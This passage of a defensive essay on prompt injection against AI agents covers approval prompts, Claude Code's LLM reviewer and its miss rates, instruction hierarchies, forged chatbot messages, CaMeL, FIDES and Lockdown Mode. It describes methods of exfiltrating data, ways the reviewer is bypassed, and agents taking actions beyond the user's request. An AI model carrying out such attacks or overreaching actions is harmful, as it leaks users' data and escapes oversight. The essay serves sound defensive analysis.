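One could object that no defence is perfect and that a model that falls for 0.41% of attacks already does better than people. In the 2021 experiment with Office macros, almost half of the participants enabled a macro in a phishing email. A company that gives a gullible clerk's work to the model becomes safer, even if nobody can prove how the model will behave. Companies already rely on spam filters that let some messages through.

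I think this argument is good as long as attacks look like most of those now on the web. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed. Almost all were direct instructions to the model to abandon its task, and the most common template was only a request for random numbers. A low success rate for crude text that nobody has adapted to the model means few successful attacks and little harm.

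It is less convincing against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Opus 4.6's rate of 17.8%, eight independent attempts would have a 79% chance of at least one success. Anthropic measured nearly that rate only after 200 attempts. The simple formula overstates how much repeated attempts help an attacker because the attempts were far from independent, probably because some situations were easy to attack and almost no attack worked in others. Even so, the measured rate more than quadrupled between the first attempt and the 200th.

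David C recommends logging what a model does, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failed attempts may give it away. This works when the attacker practises on the victim's system. But if anyone can buy access to the model, an attacker can practise on their own account and send the victim only the version that worked, so the victim's logs would contain a single attempt. For such a product, the attack success rate after 200 attempts may be a better guide than the rate after one.

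A model also differs from a clerk in that its copies are so alike. Text that fools one copy will probably fool many others, at every company that uses the model for similar work, while a phishing email that fools one employee may not fool the next. At a success rate of 2.87%, an attacker who reached 1,000 agents would succeed against about 29 of them, which may be enough for a criminal.

The harm a successful attack can do matters as much as how often attacks succeed. If an assistant only sorts incoming mail into folders, one successful attack in 250 is a nuisance. If it can send the company's forecasts to any address, the first successful attack may leak them, and a leak can't be undone. With SQL injection, developers don't have to weigh this risk, because parameterised queries prevent the attack rather than just lowering its success rate.

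### When the user wants the document obeyed

A future model that ignored every instruction in its data would soon annoy many users, because people want agents to act on instructions that somebody else wrote. They ask agents to install a program by following its manual, fix the fault described in a customer's report, or do what a colleague asks in an email. This problem arose in PromptArmor's demonstration with OpenAI's add-on for Google Sheets, where the user asked for help with an imported sheet that contained its own workflow.

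Databases never had this difficulty, since no website needs to run a customer's name as code. Spreadsheets have a mild form of it, because a few people put formulas in CSV files on purpose. LibreOffice has a checkbox for them, which works because the only choice is whether the program evaluates formulas in the file.

An agent can't treat a manual purely as data when the user has asked it to follow the manual. The user wants the agent to carry out the installation steps, but not an instruction on the same page to upload the user's passwords. Both come from the same document and may be written in the same style. To tell them apart, the agent has to judge what the user would have wanted, and attackers try to manipulate that kind of judgement.

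Zverev and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting ASIDE to applications that fix the roles in advance, such as an email program that always treats messages as data. They leave general-purpose assistants, which may have to work out a text's role during the conversation, to later research. Their limit is sensible, and it suggests that a strict boundary could be useful soonest in programs that only translate documents or sort CVs, because these programs never need to obey the documents or CVs they process.

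Some instructions on the web arguably should be followed even if the user never asked for it. In the web crawl by Khodayari and colleagues, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections. Some operators wanted to promote their own pages, but thousands of the instructions were meant to protect content, for example by telling AI systems they had no permission to use it. A model that treats every webpage as data ignores these notices along with the attacks. Developers can have a model rank instructions by their source, but someone still has to decide where website owners belong in that ranking.

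## Approval prompts and marks of origin for agents

Since a model may follow a stranger's instructions, software makers also try to catch the mistake outside the model. They can require the user's approval for each action, or check where text came from before the agent relies on it. Office used warnings and signatures against macros in much the same way.

### How often users say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, runs commands and edits files on the user's computer. It originally asked for approval before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a newer figure of 97% in August.

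Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

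The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result while promoting a replacement for the prompts. But the setting was equally artificial throughout a session, so its artificiality doesn't easily explain why the refusal rate fell.

Programmers describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

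Word 97 showed one prompt when a document opened. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's prompts require users to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and one of the interviewees complained of having to click something every ten seconds. At that rate, a user would see 12 prompts in two minutes, which is more than the number of files with macros in the 2021 Office experiment.

Claude Code users avoid approval prompts much as Office users did, by creating exemptions. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered Python or another programming language, which let any program written in that language run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

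*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent acted with automatic approval. People report accidents more often than uneventful sessions, so these numbers don't show how risky automatic approval is.

### What an approval prompt should show

In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Even a short command can be hard to judge. A request to run an installation script looks routine, but its effect depends on code in the script that the prompt doesn't display.

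To decide sensibly, the user needs to know the exact action, the data involved and the destination. For a payment, that means the amount and the receiving account; for a deletion, it means which files will be deleted and whether the user can recover them. The first approval request in Claude for Excel was inadequate because it left out the formula and the web address. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts distinguish what an agent has permission to do from what the user asked for.

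Better prompts probably help, but they don't solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the request.

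That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Clearer wording and a short session may have contributed, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Some of Yan's participants may also have welcomed the extra actions. Of those who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Few people would consider that as bad as running a destructive command.

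Yan also tested whether people do better with fewer questions. A second group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Their rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Fatigue therefore can't fully explain bad approvals.

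Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan describes the task in terms the user understands, and there is only one to read. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. An agent may also read hidden text after the user has approved the plan, so a person or a program still has to check its later actions.

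### A second model as reviewer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. It found that users often had to choose between tiresome manual approval and automated decisions they could not easily inspect. Anthropic has moved its users towards automation. On August 14, 2026, Claude Code's "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on several paid plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

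Auto mode replaces most prompts with a review by a language model. According to Anthropic's earlier post, it works like this:

1. Reading files and editing those in the project folder go ahead without review.
2. For other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, the reviewer gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer considers the action again at greater length.
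4. If it still objects, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

Anthropic has published several error rates:

| Test | Reviewer's errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
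| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |

In the comparison with the testers, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so letting them block commands too would have raised the total only to 943. A careful expert might have added more, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

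The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, but Anthropic calls it "the honest number" because the actions came from real work. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but judged that the user had consented. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the agent might overwrite the change's recorded history, which the request doesn't clearly authorise. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that used 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios and reported a miss rate of 81%, with many risky changes made through file edits that never reach the reviewer.

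If the reviewer is also a language model, the hidden text that misleads the agent could mislead it too. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the webpages and files the agent has read or the agent's explanations. This is structural separation, because ordinary software removes that material regardless of what it contains. An attacker's words can still reach the reviewer if the agent copies them into a command.

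Another set of results provides only limited evidence that auto mode works. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

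### A genuine sender and a stranger's words

The other approach is to check where text came from. Suppose a trusted colleague forwards an email from a new supplier and adds a note asking the user to deal with it. The supplier's email contains an invoice and, in hidden text, a request to send the company's customer list to an outside address. The user tells an agent to handle the colleague's message.

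If the colleague's email program signed the message, the signature can show that the message came from the colleague's account and that nobody has altered it since. The signature covers the supplier's text as well as the colleague's note, but it doesn't show that the colleague wrote the supplier's text, agreed with it or even noticed the hidden part.

An approval prompt that named only a colleague as the source would make users more likely to approve a harmful request. In the survey by Salerno et al., 57% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a request when they trusted the tool or its vendor. The Melissa virus benefited from similar trust because it arrived in emails from people the recipients knew.

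Anthropic's reviewer would have a good chance of stopping the agent from sending the customer list, since the user never asked for that. It would be less likely to stop a payment if the attacker had changed the account number on the invoice, because the user asked the agent to deal with the message, and that may include paying the invoice. The reviewer doesn't see the email, so it can't tell whether the account number came from the colleague, the supplier or a mistake by the agent. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and accepts it to keep hostile text away from the reviewer.

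### Signed tools

Signatures work for an agent's tools much as they did for macros. A tool is a program, so its publisher can sign the code, and the agent's software can refuse to install an altered copy. A company can also restrict its staff to tools from approved publishers, and neither check depends on a model's judgement.

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Each tool has a name and a description, which the model reads when deciding what to use. Yan points out that no central authority verifies that the name and description fully describe what the tool does. A signature should therefore cover the description as well as the code, or an attacker could change the description without invalidating the signature.

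Even then, as with macros, a valid signature wouldn't show that the tool was harmless. And if the tool runs on its maker's server, customers have no copy of the code to check, so the maker can change it without their knowledge.

In the example, the agent might use a properly signed tool to fetch the colleague's email. The signature would cover the tool but not the message, so a tool that works as its publisher intended can still deliver an attacker's instructions.

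### Signed prompts

*Signed-Prompt* (2024) proposes signing the instructions too. A separate program, an encoder, converts authorised commands into a signed form, and an adjusted model is supposed to act on signed commands and ignore ordinary ones. But the model itself has to tell the two apart, so the protection again depends on what it has learned.

*A2AS* (2025) moves the check into ordinary software, which calculates a fingerprint from a prompt's content, its origin and other details. Before the model reads the prompt, the application checks the fingerprint and can reject a prompt that doesn't match. An altered prompt can't get past this check through its wording.

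A mark of origin could prove that the user really asked the agent to handle the colleague's email, and that the email hadn't changed since it reached the company. But the hidden instruction was already in the email when it arrived, so it would pass the check along with the rest of the text.

The email program could instead mark the colleague's note and the supplier's text separately. That would be more useful, but the program would have to know where one ends and the other begins. Forwarding a message often copies the original into the new message's text, where anyone can edit it, so the program would have to guess who wrote which lines.

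### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives more weight to instructions from some sources than from others and doesn't need signatures. The company's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, which the model uses to resolve conflicts.

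The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already covered cases like the forwarded email by requiring a model to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information by default. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the ranking in a later version as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged", although the document's list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties.

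Under this ranking, the supplier's hidden request has no authority of its own, because it reached the agent through a tool. If the user had told the agent never to share customer data, that instruction would clearly take precedence. But most users wouldn't think to say that when asking an agent to deal with an email. The hidden request may not conflict with anything the user has said, so the model has to infer that the user would object.

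The colleague's note has the same low rank as the supplier's text because both arrived in one email, but the user wants the agent to act on the note. By asking the agent to handle the message, the user has given the colleague's words some authority. The model must decide how much, and whether any of it extends to the supplier. That depends on what the user meant, which can't be determined from the ranking.

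### Chatbots that accepted forged labels

A ranking by source also works only if the labels are correct, and the software around the model has to ensure that. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 chatbot plug-ins for websites, which were found on more than 10,000 sites.

Eight of the plug-ins, used by about 8,000 sites, stored the conversation in the visitor's browser. The browser sent the whole conversation back to the server with each new message, and the plug-in passed it to the model without checking whether the visitor had changed it. A visitor could therefore invent earlier replies from the chatbot. In seven of the eight plug-ins, the visitor could also add a system message, which normally carries the website owner's instructions.

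The researchers tried this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plug-in, asking each chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged chatbot reply on 55%.

They also measured the effect of the labels in a simulation. The chatbot was supposed to sell water bottles, and the attack tried to make it write computer code. With a system prompt that set no strict limits, the attack succeeded against five OpenAI models at these rates:

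| Label on the attacker's instructions | Success |
|---|---|
| User | 0% |
| Assistant (the chatbot's own replies) | 52% |
| System | 98% |

The models had learned to rank instructions by source, which protected them as long as the attacker's text carried the user label. Newer models may resist the same text better, but they still cannot detect that a plug-in has mislabeled it.

Some plug-ins mislabelled text even without forgery. Fifteen plug-ins could copy material from the website to help the chatbot answer questions, without separating the owner's text from customers' reviews. Seven of these gave the copied text to the model as system messages, so a stranger's review could carry the authority of the site's owner. On 13 of 100 randomly chosen shopping sites, the chatbot could already repeat details from customer reviews. In the simulation, attacks in copied text succeeded least often when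 the text carried the tool label, and up to five times as often under other labels.

The forged conversations are easy to prevent. Kaya and colleagues recommend keeping the conversation on the server or signing each message with a secret key that stays there. The maker of the most popular plug-in moved the conversation to its server within about two months of hearing from them. Another maker was reluctant because some customers' systems relied on changing messages, and it only added a warning to its logs.

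Signatures suit this problem well, since the server only needs to check whether it produced an earlier reply. They wouldn't help with malicious instructions in reviews, because if a chatbot repeated one, the server would sign that reply like any other.

### When signed and unsigned text meet

The software finishes checking signatures before the model starts work. The model then reads the user's signed request and the supplier's unsigned text together. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the model's attention mechanism doesn't distinguish instructions from untrusted data.

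A valid signature on the request proves that the user made it and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the agent's next action follows from it. If the agent prepares a payment, the amount may come from the user and the account number from the supplier, and the signature can't show which text determined either. Signing the agent's output wouldn't help, because it would only prove which agent produced the payment order, and that agent could be passing on somebody else's words, as a colleague might.

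An application can still make good use of signatures if it strictly controls how signed and unsigned text mix. For some tasks, it can refuse to show the model any unsigned text. For others, it can treat everything the model writes after reading unsigned text as unsigned too, however the request began. The payment would then need the user's approval again, and the prompt would have to show the account number and its source, the supplier's email.

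## Removing and confining what an agent can do

An approval prompt for the supplier's payment helps only if somebody notices that the account number is wrong, but removing the agent's ability to make payments works even if nobody does. Microsoft took this approach when it turned off DDE in Word, as did OpenAI when it removed script generation from its Google Sheets add-on. An agent's main abilities are harder to give up because they are usually the reason for using it.

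### Three abilities and one leak

PromptArmor's attack on Claude for Excel needed the agent to have three abilities. The agent had to be able to read outside data, because the hidden instruction was in a table of industry statistics. It also had to be able to read the company's confidential forecast, which was the information worth stealing. Finally, it had to be able to write a formula that made the spreadsheet request a picture from a web address, because that request sent the forecast's figures out as part of the address.

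Removing any one of the three stops this leak, but each removal has a different price:

| Ability removed | Harm that ends | Use that is lost | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outside data | Strangers can no longer instruct the agent | Industry comparisons, imported invoices and exports | The agent's own mistakes |
| Reading confidential cells | The agent cannot leak the forecast | Any analysis of the company's own figures | Hidden text can distort the results or damage cells the agent can edit |
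| Causing network requests | Data cannot leave without a person's help | Live prices, web searches, pictures from the web | Hidden text can still change cells or produce a wrong answer |

This analyst needs both sets of figures but doesn't need pictures from the web, so network access is the ability they would miss least. It is difficult to remove completely, because even if the agent has no connection of its own, the spreadsheet makes the request when it evaluates the formula. A block has to cover every function that can contact an outside address. It also has to last, because a formula the agent writes today may run when a colleague opens the workbook tomorrow.

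Outside data is hard to exclude because a supplier's text looks like the company's own once a colleague has pasted it into the workbook.

The analyst could also have one session read the statistics and return a few averages without seeing the forecast, then use an ordinary formula to compare the averages with the forecast. The averages might be false, but the session can't pass on instructions if the analyst accepts only numbers from it.

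### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison, who had also coined the term "prompt injection", named the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated data leaks of this kind, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

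That works when one vendor controls the whole product, but users of MCP combine tools from different makers, none of whom can see what the combination allows. Even a single tool can supply all three parts. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could publish what it found by proposing a change to a public project.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

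- **A.** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B.** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. Property C is rightly broader than Willison's third part, because an agent that overwrites a company's accounts does serious damage without sending anything to anybody.

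Meta allows an agent to change its combination during a session if the change is one-way. The analyst's agent could fetch the statistics from the web, lose its network access, and only then open the forecast. The network would have to stay off until a new session began, because the stranger's text would still be in the agent's context. Meta also suggests letting an agent visit only web addresses that trusted sources have supplied, and none that it has composed itself, which would have stopped the picture formula.

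Under the rule, Meta accepts human approval as a way of limiting property C, so a user who approves everything gives the agent all three properties. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval works poorly for background tasks because nobody is watching them.

### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text cannot change

Under the Rule of Two, one stranger's email affects what the whole agent may do for the rest of the session. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, instead splits the agent so that the part that decides what to do never reads the email.

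Willison had proposed a similar split in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. The DeepMind researchers found a weakness in it. If the reading model looks up Bob's address in some meeting notes, hidden text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the planning model will send Bob's document there. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL deals with this. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

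1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns something in the form of an email address.
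4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system built on CaMeL, each value has tags for its sources and for the people who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule to those tags. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

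As with a parameterised query, the command is complete before the untrusted value arrives, so nothing in the email can add a step. But a database only compares the value with its entries, whereas here the value determines who receives a message, so CaMeL needs the tags and rules. For the forwarded invoice, the tags would show that the account number came from the supplier's email, information that was unavailable to Anthropic's automated reviewer.

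### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack applications, and attacks hidden in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on this benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the competing system.

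An attack can fail simply because the agent gave up early. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined runs of CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that much of the protection came from cases where both the attack and the user's task failed. Typically, the program fetched the data and then stopped. A low rate of successful attacks is therefore weak evidence of a good defense unless the agent also completed the user's tasks in the same runs.

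CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test based on AgentDojo, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%.

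Older models account for most of that fall. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. On this benchmark, CaMeL made the best models somewhat less useful with almost no measurable gain in security. The reason to use it with such models is that attackers adapt, and adaptive attacks broke most of the defences that had looked nearly perfect on fixed tests.

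Those experiments also understate the drawbacks, because they used only the fixed plan and left out the rules about data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's rules halves the number of banking tasks it completes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that running two models also takes 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task as running an agent without a defence.

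### Where the tracking stops

CaMeL protects only what passes through its interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of some job applicants. One agent read a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider.

The first two agents stored the text without letting it affect their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent messaged Julie and emailed the outsider. Formula injection through a CSV export works the same way.

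Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and values, and by making the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. After that, no attack succeeded, and the two strongest models lost less than one further percentage point in task completion.

Garby and colleagues found subtler gaps. For example, CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a program changes it in response to secret data. But if the program leaves the variable unchanged because an account balance is high, the variable gets no label, even though its value reveals something about the balance. Their system closes such gaps with computer-checked proofs, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in the banking tests.

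Other researchers check the agent's program before it runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have agents write code in a version of the language Scala whose compiler tracks access to files and the network. Confidential data is kept in a wrapper that allows only calculations with no outside effects, and the compiler rejects code that would send the contents anywhere. They report no significant loss in task performance.

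### FIDES: a Mark of the Web that spreads

Microsoft's FIDES also relies on where data came from, but it lets the planning model decide on one action at a time and adjusts what the agent may do as the task proceeds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it.

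The trust label does the job that the Mark of the Web does for files, since it depends on a text's origin and not on its wording. But copied cells lose that mark, whereas FIDES passes its labels on to everything the agent derives from the data. If any source is untrusted, so is the result. For the second label, only people who may read every source may read the result:

readers(summary) = readers(forecast) ∩ readers(salaries)

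If Ann, Ben and Cara may read the forecast, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read the salaries, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben and Cara.

Once untrusted text enters the planning model's context, FIDES treats the whole context as untrusted and blocks tools with serious consequences, such as those that make payments. To avoid blocking them needlessly, FIDES can store the text under a name and show the planning model only the name. The planning model can then have a separate model summarise three emails, and send the summary to a colleague without reading the emails itself. It can also ask the separate model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker may be able to change the answer but can't insert an instruction into a "yes" or "no".

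In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its rules, and none against FIDES with its rules. The last figure is less impressive given that the researchers labelled as untrusted every kind of field that the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a company would have to work out for itself which fields strangers can write in.

With GPT-4o as the model, the agents completed these shares of the tasks when nobody was attacking:

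| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding the text restored much of the performance lost under the rules, except in travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o struggled with the stored names. OpenAI's o1, which is better at such planning, raised the travel figure to 68%.

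Some of the failures were intended, because FIDES is supposed to stop an agent from following instructions it reads in a file. Many banking tasks asked the agent to do that, for example by scheduling a payment.

### Fewer questions for the user

Comparisons like this one may be unfair to FIDES. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on FIDES, point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that real agents without such rules ask for approval before important actions. The benchmarks don't count those interruptions. Using o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks without any approval, and FIDES finished 50.1%. A version that knew the rules and planned around them reached 59.1%.

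The number of approval prompts matters because people in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers refused fewer dangerous actions as the prompts accumulated. The Microsoft researchers counted the approvals each agent would need but didn't test whether people would answer them well.

Kolluri and colleagues' version can also ask the user to declare a text trustworthy. If an email contains ten errands, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but it is in effect Office's "Enable Content" button again. A user who vouches for the email also vouches for any errand hidden in it, and the rules that would have stopped that errand no longer apply.

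### Settings that limit the network

Few customers could build a system like CaMeL, but some products now let them turn abilities off. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting for organisations on February 13, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts from June 4. Lockdown Mode restricts the ways data can leave ChatGPT, but it doesn't remove private data or untrusted text.

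In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of webpages instead of live ones. Reading a stored copy sends no request outside OpenAI's network, so data can't leave in a web address. The setting also turns off Agent mode and deep research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and prevents users from giving network access to code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.

Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT less useful. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that search results may be out of date or missing, and that ChatGPT may not display pictures in its answers. Personal users also lose the shopping and finance features. In company-managed workspaces, the setting does not automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them to avoid actions that write data where an attacker might see it.

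Lockdown Mode is off by default, as Office's 2016 macro block was, and OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users. A user can also disable it for a single chat, and is most likely to do so when a task needs the web.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has its own network setting, which Lockdown Mode does not affect. Developers can restrict Codex to a list of approved sites and to certain kinds of request. If they turn network access on, they see an "Elevated Risk" label, a warning much like those in Office. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* concedes that the industry has not yet fully addressed the risks of some of these features.

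### Whether a confined agent is still worth having

One obvious objection to confinement is that it removes the generality people want from agents. Supporters of confinement concede this. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs constrain agents and "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers think the added security is worth the lost generality.

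How useful a confined agent is depends on the work. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent had to see the data before it could decide what to do. This was true of 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, compared with 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. A confined agent can therefore still summarise, file and forward most documents. It cannot safely make whatever payment a bill specifies, though a company might not want any agent to do that unsupervised.

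The objection is stronger for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote the whole plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it could foresee. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo, and roughly half of its steps never ran. This design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Customers who pay for a leading model may not accept that loss to prevent an attack they have never experienced.

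### When only the answer is wrong

Confinement also does little to prevent false reports. If one of the three emails in the FIDES example contains hidden instructions, the separate model may return an empty summary, and the agent will send that summary to the colleague without breaking any rule. OpenAI likewise warns that instructions hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer in Lockdown Mode.

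An attacker can use an agent's false answer to get a person to do what the agent can't. An agent without network access might report that the most expensive supplier is the cheapest, and the analyst would then place the order. Similarly, an agent that can't contact a website can still show the user a link to one.

The fixed plan in CaMeL has the same weakness. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan included a reasonable step for closing cookie notices, the model that read the screen found the fake one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site without departing from the plan. CaMeL's rules can't easily prevent this, because a rule can cover sending an email, but the effect of a click depends on what is clicked.

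Still, a false report is usually less dangerous than an unnoticed leak. The analyst can check a price against the supplier's own page before ordering, but cannot recall a forecast that has already left the company. Origin labels could also help the analyst catch false reports, if the agent showed which figures came from outside.

### Where attackers might go next

After Microsoft blocked macros in files from the internet in 2022, attackers switched to disk images, shortcuts and OneNote files, which could still get their code to run. Stopping an agent from sending data out, by contrast, doesn't depend on how the hidden text got in. If the agent can't send data out after reading either a spreadsheet or an email, an attacker gains nothing by moving the text from one to the other.

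The attacker can look for another way to get data out, however, and Willison calls the possible ways for a tool to send it "almost limitless". Researchers have already used a picture formula in Claude for Excel, a script in OpenAI's add-on and a false login button in Copilot. These demonstrations show that a vendor has many routes to find, but they were in different products, so unlike Proofpoint's figures they don't show criminals changing their methods in response to a block.

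A list of approved sites limits where an agent can send data, but an approved site may itself accept contributions from anyone, as GitHub does. An attacker could have the agent post the data there and then read it like any other visitor. Attackers can also target products without the restriction. If an employee uses Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT but gives the same confidential files to Codex with unrestricted internet access, an attacker could still extract them through Codex.
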